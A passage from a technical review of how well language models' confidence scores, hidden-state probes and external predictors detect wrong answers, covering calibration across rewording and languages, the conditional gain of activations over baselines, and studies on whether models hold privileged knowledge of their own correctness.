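| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

P(IK) is a probe on the hidden state at the end of the question, so it cannot distinguish between answers and its sensitivity is zero. SAPLMA uses the hidden state at the end of the answer and had the highest sensitivity, but its score also changed the most when the instruction was reworded. The standard deviation of its score across rewordings was 0.11, which can easily move an answer across a threshold.

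The second row shows a flaw in the measures. Platt scaling appears to make the score much more robust and much less sensitive, but it only squeezes the scores into a narrower range and keeps the answers in the same order. Any score that hardly varies will look robust. Converting scores to percentiles before measuring would remove most of this effect. For a system with a fixed threshold, an engineer can count how often rewording changes a decision from accept to refuse.

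### Confidence in another language

Translation changes the wording much more. Du and colleagues tested models that return a probability for each option so that software can act on the probabilities directly. On the same questions, accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower in other languages than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower.

Each model's threshold was set so that 95% of the accepted answers in English were right. At the same thresholds, accuracy among accepted answers averaged 92.6% in the other languages. In Tamil it was 90.0%, so the error rate was twice what was intended, even though the models accepted fewer answers.

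Recalibration can repair only part of this, because the ranking got worse too. The AUROC was 0.889 in English and averaged 0.867 in the other languages. New thresholds could restore 95% accuracy, but coverage was then 73% on average and 60% in Tamil, compared with 85% in English. Setting those thresholds requires labelled answers in each language. With 50 labelled answers, accuracy on new answers was 93.7%, and with 200 it was 94.7%.

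The underlying language model made a large difference, which a test in English would not have revealed. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.4 points of accuracy on average, while those built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) studied seven languages with multiple-choice questions, and calibration was also best in English. Token probabilities were the best calibrated signal, followed by agreement between answers, then confidence expressed in words. Confidence stated as a number was the worst calibrated.

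## Testing what each signal adds

An AUROC judges one score at a time. An engineer deciding whether to store activations or pay for repeated answers needs a different number: how much a signal improves a score that already uses everything else. This is the signal's conditional gain:

gain = AUROC(baseline with the new signal) − AUROC(baseline)

The baseline is the best score the engineer can build without the signal.

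### Why a strong signal can add nothing

An idealized case shows that a signal's gain may have little to do with how well it does alone. Suppose an output score and a new signal both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. For right predictions, the output score is higher by d₁ on average and the new signal by d₂. The two have a correlation of r among right predictions and the same correlation among wrong ones. The best weighted sum then separates right from wrong by D standard deviations, where

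D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁·d₂) / (1 − r²)

Its AUROC is Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d₁ = 1.5, the output score alone has an AUROC of 0.86. The table shows what three different signals would add.

| d₂ | New signal alone | Correlation r | Both together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.11 |

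A signal with an AUROC of 0.80 adds nothing if it is only a noisier copy of the output score. The conditional redundancy Shin and Kim found with CANARY is a milder case of the same problem.

The signal in the last row can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones by itself, so selecting signals by their standalone AUROC would exclude it. But it is correlated with part of the noise in the output score. Answer length can work this way, because a meta-model that receives it can adjust for the low sequence probabilities of long answers.

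### The procedure

1. Collect every signal that will be available in use except the new one, including simple facts about the input, such as its length and topic.
2. Combine them as well as possible, and check that the combination is at least as good as its best single member.
3. Add the new signal, keeping the same folds, the same kind of model and the same amount of tuning.
4. Report the AUROC of the baseline, of the new signal alone and of both together, along with the difference and its interval, found by resampling whole groups of related items.

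The difference by itself is not enough, because a large one can come from a good signal or from a poor baseline.

### Hidden states on two cybersecurity tasks

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* follows this procedure for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the first of two tasks, a model reads the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and must recall its catalogue identifier. An answer counts as an error if it contains an invented identifier, meaning one that appears in neither the prompt nor the catalogue. A real identifier that belongs to a different entry does not count as an error. The second task consists of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

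The baseline is the stack described earlier without its hidden-state model, which leaves five scores. The full stack adds that model's score, which is based on the hidden state from a layer 70% of the way through the network, a depth the researchers chose in advance. The second-level regression receives the same five scores in both cases, so any difference comes from the added score.

| Model and task | Errors / answers | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
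|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 693 / 8,664 | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Llama, identifiers | 339 / 8,810 | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 318 / 1,750 | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 328 / 1,746 | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |

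All four intervals exclude zero, but only the Qwen runs were a confirmatory test of a plan the researchers had fixed before looking at the labels. The hidden states alone did much better on identifiers than on multiple choice, but they added much less to the baseline on identifiers, partly because there was little room for improvement. With a baseline of 0.9889, even a perfect score could add only 0.0111. As a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC, the gains are about 14% for both models on identifiers, and 16% and 24% on multiple choice, so the two tasks differ less by this measure than in raw gains.

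The identifier baseline is so strong because most identifiers occur in both the training and the test data, so a meta-model can memorize which ones are fake. A model that used only the text of Qwen's identifiers had an AUROC of 0.983. In a variant, the researchers divided the identifiers into five blocks and tested each block with models trained on the other four. Qwen's baseline fell to 0.809, and the gain from hidden states rose to 0.029, with an interval from 0.014 to 0.043. The variant also redefined the labels, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable, but the hidden states seem to add more when the meta-model can't rely on memorized identifiers.

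The intervals also show how much data such a test needs. With 318 errors, the gain for Qwen on multiple choice is uncertain by about ±0.010. With 100 errors, the uncertainty would be roughly ±0.018, so the test could easily miss a real gain of 0.01.

### How a weak baseline inflates the gain

The researchers repeated the comparison without token probabilities or agreement between samples. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, the baseline score fell from 0.820 to 0.568, while the score with hidden states fell only from 0.849 to 0.825. The apparent contribution of the hidden states therefore grew almost ninefold, from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the complete system performed worse.

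This happens because the network computes its token probabilities from its hidden states, so the hidden states contain much of the same information. If the baseline leaves out the probabilities, some of the gain attributed to the hidden states comes from information already available in the output. The same problem can affect comparisons with a single prompted confidence, as in *LLM Microscope*.

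The original baseline had a less obvious gap for Llama. It included only the text of the chosen option, but Llama's typical response was 886 characters long, whereas Qwen usually answered with a single letter. Adding the full response raised the baseline score from 0.747 to 0.769, but it raised the score with hidden states only from 0.806 to 0.808. The gain from hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039, with an interval from 0.026 to 0.052. About a third of what the hidden states seemed to add was available in the visible text.

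The gain might shrink further with a better baseline. The text models only assigned weights to words and short character strings, and a trained text encoder could extract more. The baseline also lacked semantic entropy.

Combining the baseline's signals poorly can also inflate the gain. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, token probabilities and agreement alone reached 0.826, slightly more than the five-source baseline. The gain is 0.029 over that baseline but 0.023 over the two signals alone. Step 2 of the procedure is meant to detect this problem.

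The opposite mistake is to extract too little information from the hidden states. On multiple choice, a small neural network modelled on SAPLMA gave a gain of only 0.005 from the Qwen vectors, with an interval that included zero, while logistic regression on the same vectors gave 0.029. But extracting more information doesn't always add much to the baseline. On the identifier task, the researchers turned each identifier into a statement that it exists and probed the hidden state at its end. This raised the AUROC of the hidden states alone from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain over the baseline rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

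### Hard questions or self-knowledge

A real gain from adding hidden states does not establish what information they contain. A probe may detect that this particular model failed to recall a fact, or that the question is of a kind that most models get wrong. Only the first is privileged knowledge, meaning information about a model's own correctness that an outside observer cannot recover from the same input.

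Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well one can predict whether Llama 3 8B will answer a question correctly without using Llama's hidden states or its answer. They passed each question through a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters and trained a small network to make the prediction from the resulting vector. They call the network's performance the approximate question-side effect (AQE). On six sets of questions, its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83.

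Several shortcuts make this possible. A model may be good at science and weak at history, so the topic predicts its success. Yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by guessing. Faulty answer keys also help. If a key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" will be marked wrong, and a predictor can learn which kinds of question have such keys. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* cites *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) for the warning that irrelevant cues in a dataset can produce high detection scores.

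On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, a probe on Llama's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.888, and the sentence encoder had 0.826. Seo and colleagues attribute the difference of 0.062 to self-awareness. When the training and test questions covered different topics, the scores fell to 0.703 and 0.576, and the difference grew to 0.128. They conclude that information about the model matters more once the shortcuts are gone.

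That conclusion is doubtful, because AUROCs aren't additive. In the idealized case above with r = 0, a second signal must have an AUROC of 0.78 on its own to raise the combined AUROC from 0.826 to 0.888, but only 0.69 to raise it from 0.576 to 0.703. By this estimate, the information about the model was weaker on new topics. On Explain, a set of questions with long answers, even the simple difference in AUROC fell on new topics, from 0.153 to 0.067.

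Their results show more clearly that conditional gain can depend on the topic. They also prompted Llama to answer in one word and used the softmax probabilities of the first token as a confidence score. Adding the probe raised the AUROC of this score from 0.692 to 0.890 on familiar ParaRel topics, but only from 0.731 to 0.761 on new topics. The gain from activations shrank from 0.20 to 0.03, so an engineer who measured it only on familiar topics would greatly overestimate the gain on new ones.

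### Baselines that include difficulty

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) introduces a set of 784 questions to separate whether a model knows a fact from how recent the fact is. Tests often contrast well-known older facts with events after a model's training data ends, so a probe can do well just by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The new set also includes obscure older facts, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars.

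Kazei compared each probe with the best of four models that used only features of the question. One used the question's words, another used simple numerical features, and the other two added the topic and the expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden state just before the answer predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best question-only model, which is within the variation between folds. The gap was 7.4 points for predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. This is easier to predict from that hidden state because the state determines the first word of the answer, and nearly all refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff".

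On PopQA, which asks about people, places and works of varying fame, the margin for correctness was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.8 for Qwen3-4B and 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. Model size does not explain Llama's much larger margin, since Llama falls between the two Qwen models. Kazei attributes it to a stage in Llama's training that taught the model to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly.

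The 24.9-point margin still doesn't establish privileged knowledge. A model that counts words can't estimate the fame of a name it hasn't seen, but another large language model might be able to. The baselines also didn't use the output, so the margin doesn't measure how much an engineer would gain over using token probabilities.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* controls for question difficulty in another way. Its model runs the same 48 layers four times for each token, and the probe reads the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the text states an answer. On 1,164 logic questions, adding the hidden states to token probabilities raised AUROC by 0.153. When the baseline also included six facts about the question, such as the number of proof steps, the hidden states added 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. One of the six facts was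 the correct option, which a system in use would not have, so this baseline is stricter than one an engineer would use.

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question fully controls for question difficulty. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline, so it had picked up more than difficulty. However, a simple word-based classifier using the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so an outsider could find this signal in the text.

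The timing of the answers may explain the probe's accuracy. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer came earlier than the right one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the rest, so it may have detected signs that the model was about to answer too soon. On grade-school maths problems, the probe chose correctly in 53% of 253 pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

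### Whether another model can predict as well

The most direct test of whether a model has privileged knowledge of itself is to compare its predictions about its own performance with those of an equally capable model. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned language models to predict whether a particular model would answer MMLU questions correctly. Given only the question, Llama 3 70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5 72B predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy.

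These two figures reveal little, because Llama answers 78.3% of the questions correctly, and a predictor that always said "right" would do just as well. The AUROCs are more informative:

| Predictor | Llama's success, question only | Qwen's success, question only | Llama's success, response shown | Qwen's success, response shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.788 | 0.784 |
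| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.875 | 0.838 |

Qwen is the better predictor in every column, probably because it is the stronger model. To allow for that, we can compare the average of the two cases where a model predicts its own correctness with the average of the two where it predicts the other model's. With only the question as input, self-prediction averages 0.755 and cross-prediction 0.743, a difference of about 0.013. For two pairs of smaller models, the same calculation gives differences of 0.009 and 0.005. Each test had only about 3,500 questions, so differences this small may be due to chance. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their correctness, and these figures are at least as consistent with a little as with none.

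Once the predictor sees the response, self-prediction does worse than cross-prediction by an average of 0.017. A model that gave a wrong answer because of a mistaken belief will often accept that answer when checking it. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B judged four other models' answers with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.84, but its own with an AUROC of 0.79.

Xiao and colleagues also tested what information a predictor needs. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B would answer correctly, training it either on Llama's record alone or on the records of eight models. They call the second version a generalized correctness model. The table gives the AUROC.

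| What the predictor sees | Trained on Llama's record | Trained on eight models' records |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The question alone provides most of the performance above chance. The letter helps because the predictor can compare it with what it has learned, and the full response adds the reasoning and phrasing. The generalized model also trained on eight times as many examples. When both versions trained until they stopped improving, the generalized model's lead with the full response fell from 0.033 to 0.018.

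A generalized predictor can be useful when a provider keeps replacing the model behind a service. Without training on Phi-3-mini's record, it had an AUROC of 0.876 for that model, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on that record. It transferred less well to new kinds of questions. After training on MMLU, it still ranked TriviaQA answers well, but its calibration error was 10.5 percentage points. Recalibrating on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 3.1 points.

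### Questions on which two models differ

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide privileged knowledge, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose that on 80 of 100 questions, models A and B are either both right or both wrong. A score that perfectly predicts when B is right would also predict A's correctness on those 80 questions, without containing any information specific to A, and would be wrong about A on the other 20.

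One study tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. For each model, it trained linear probes to predict whether the model would answer correctly, using the hidden state at the end of the question. Some probes used the model's own hidden states, and others used those of another model given the same question. The training data included all questions, but the decisive test used only those that one model got right and the other got wrong, which made up about 20% of the factual questions.

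On the complete test sets, a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage. On the factual questions where the models differed, the model's own hidden states did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was still 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers, when a larger model, Qwen3-32B, was added to the comparison, though two of the nine differences were no longer statistically significant.

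Ashuach and colleagues summarize the advantage as about 5% of the distance between the best competitor's AUROC and 1, not five points of AUROC. The shares also imply that correct answers on TriviaQA were hard to predict. Gemma's advantage of 0.034 there is 6.8% of the distance, so the best competitor must have scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own hidden states about 0.53. For Llama, the scores were roughly 0.49 and 0.50. On average across layers, then, Llama's own hidden states were almost no help in predicting which of these questions it would get right. The best layers did better, with about 0.56 for Gemma compared with 0.48 for its best competitor.

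The selection also puts other models' hidden states at a disadvantage. If another model's hidden states contain information about that model's own success, that information is misleading on the selected questions. Part of the gap may come from this disadvantage, so the gap may overstate how useful a model's own hidden states are. The finding that hidden states contain something specific to each model still holds, because the disadvantage arises only if they do.

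The advantage was near zero in the early layers and appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, which fits the idea that it reflects factual recall. Much of the signal seems to be familiarity with particular names. In a separate test on complete question sets, probes given only the names and nouns from factual questions kept 54 to 75% of their above-chance performance.

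On maths problems, a model's own hidden states had no advantage, even on problems where the models differed. The evidence comes mostly from MATH, which had 2,500 to 3,000 such problems per pair of models, while the other dataset had only about 140 to 220. The models answered factual questions within 32 tokens but could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning on a maths problem. A probe at the end of a maths question therefore reads the network before it has computed most of the steps that decide the outcome, so the result doesn't rule out privileged knowledge later in the reasoning.

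### Whether the findings conflict

The results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Xiao et al. and Ashuach et al. both found no reliable advantage for self-prediction on complete sets of questions. But a small advantage on a fifth of the questions would barely change the overall average, particularly on MMLU, which mixes factual recall with reasoning.

The AQE results are also consistent with this. The sentence encoder encodes few facts, so it can identify a history question but probably not an obscure treaty. A larger model could predict some of the difficulty that the encoder misses, so attributing all of that difficulty to self-knowledge overstates self-knowledge. The same applies to the word-based baselines for PopQA. Replacing the encoder and these baselines with another language model, similar in size to the one being tested, removes most of the apparent self-knowledge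 on factual questions, but perhaps not all of it.

None of these tests covers the largest current commercial models, whose activations outside researchers cannot access. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern as the smaller models on two of the three factual datasets and no advantage on the third.

### Usefulness and introspection

Whether activations improve a self-assessment, whether they contain privileged knowledge and whether the model itself uses the information are separate matters, and each needs its own comparison:

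| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The activations are useful | The best available score with and without them | Gain of 0.039 for Llama on multiple choice |
| They contain privileged knowledge | The same probe on another model's activations for the same input | Advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 on factual questions where models differ |
| The model uses the information | Its behaviour after someone changes the activations | No consistent change in the looped model's success, with seven ways of choosing the change |

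The 0.039 gain suggests that the base classifier's activations are useful, but it isn't evidence of introspection, because nobody tested whether another model's hidden states would have added as much. This may not matter to an engineer, since the base classifier has already computed its own activations, while a second language model would need a separate forward pass.

A separate model can also predict whether a model's answers are right better than the model itself can. On MMLU, the generalized correctness model, with 8 billion parameters, predicted the success of Llama 3 70B with an AUROC of 0.849. Llama's own estimates of the probability that its answers were right reached only 0.584. Llama had no training on past results, so the comparison mostly shows the benefit of that training.

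A signal's usefulness also depends on when it is used. In the looped model, once the system had four finished answers to compare, the early probe added nothing measurable to decisions about which answers to reject. The area under the risk-coverage curve changed by −0.0004, with an interval from −0.0014 to 0.0005. After 48 tokens there are no finished answers to compare, so a system meant to stop failing attempts early would have to rely on the probe or on the text written so far.
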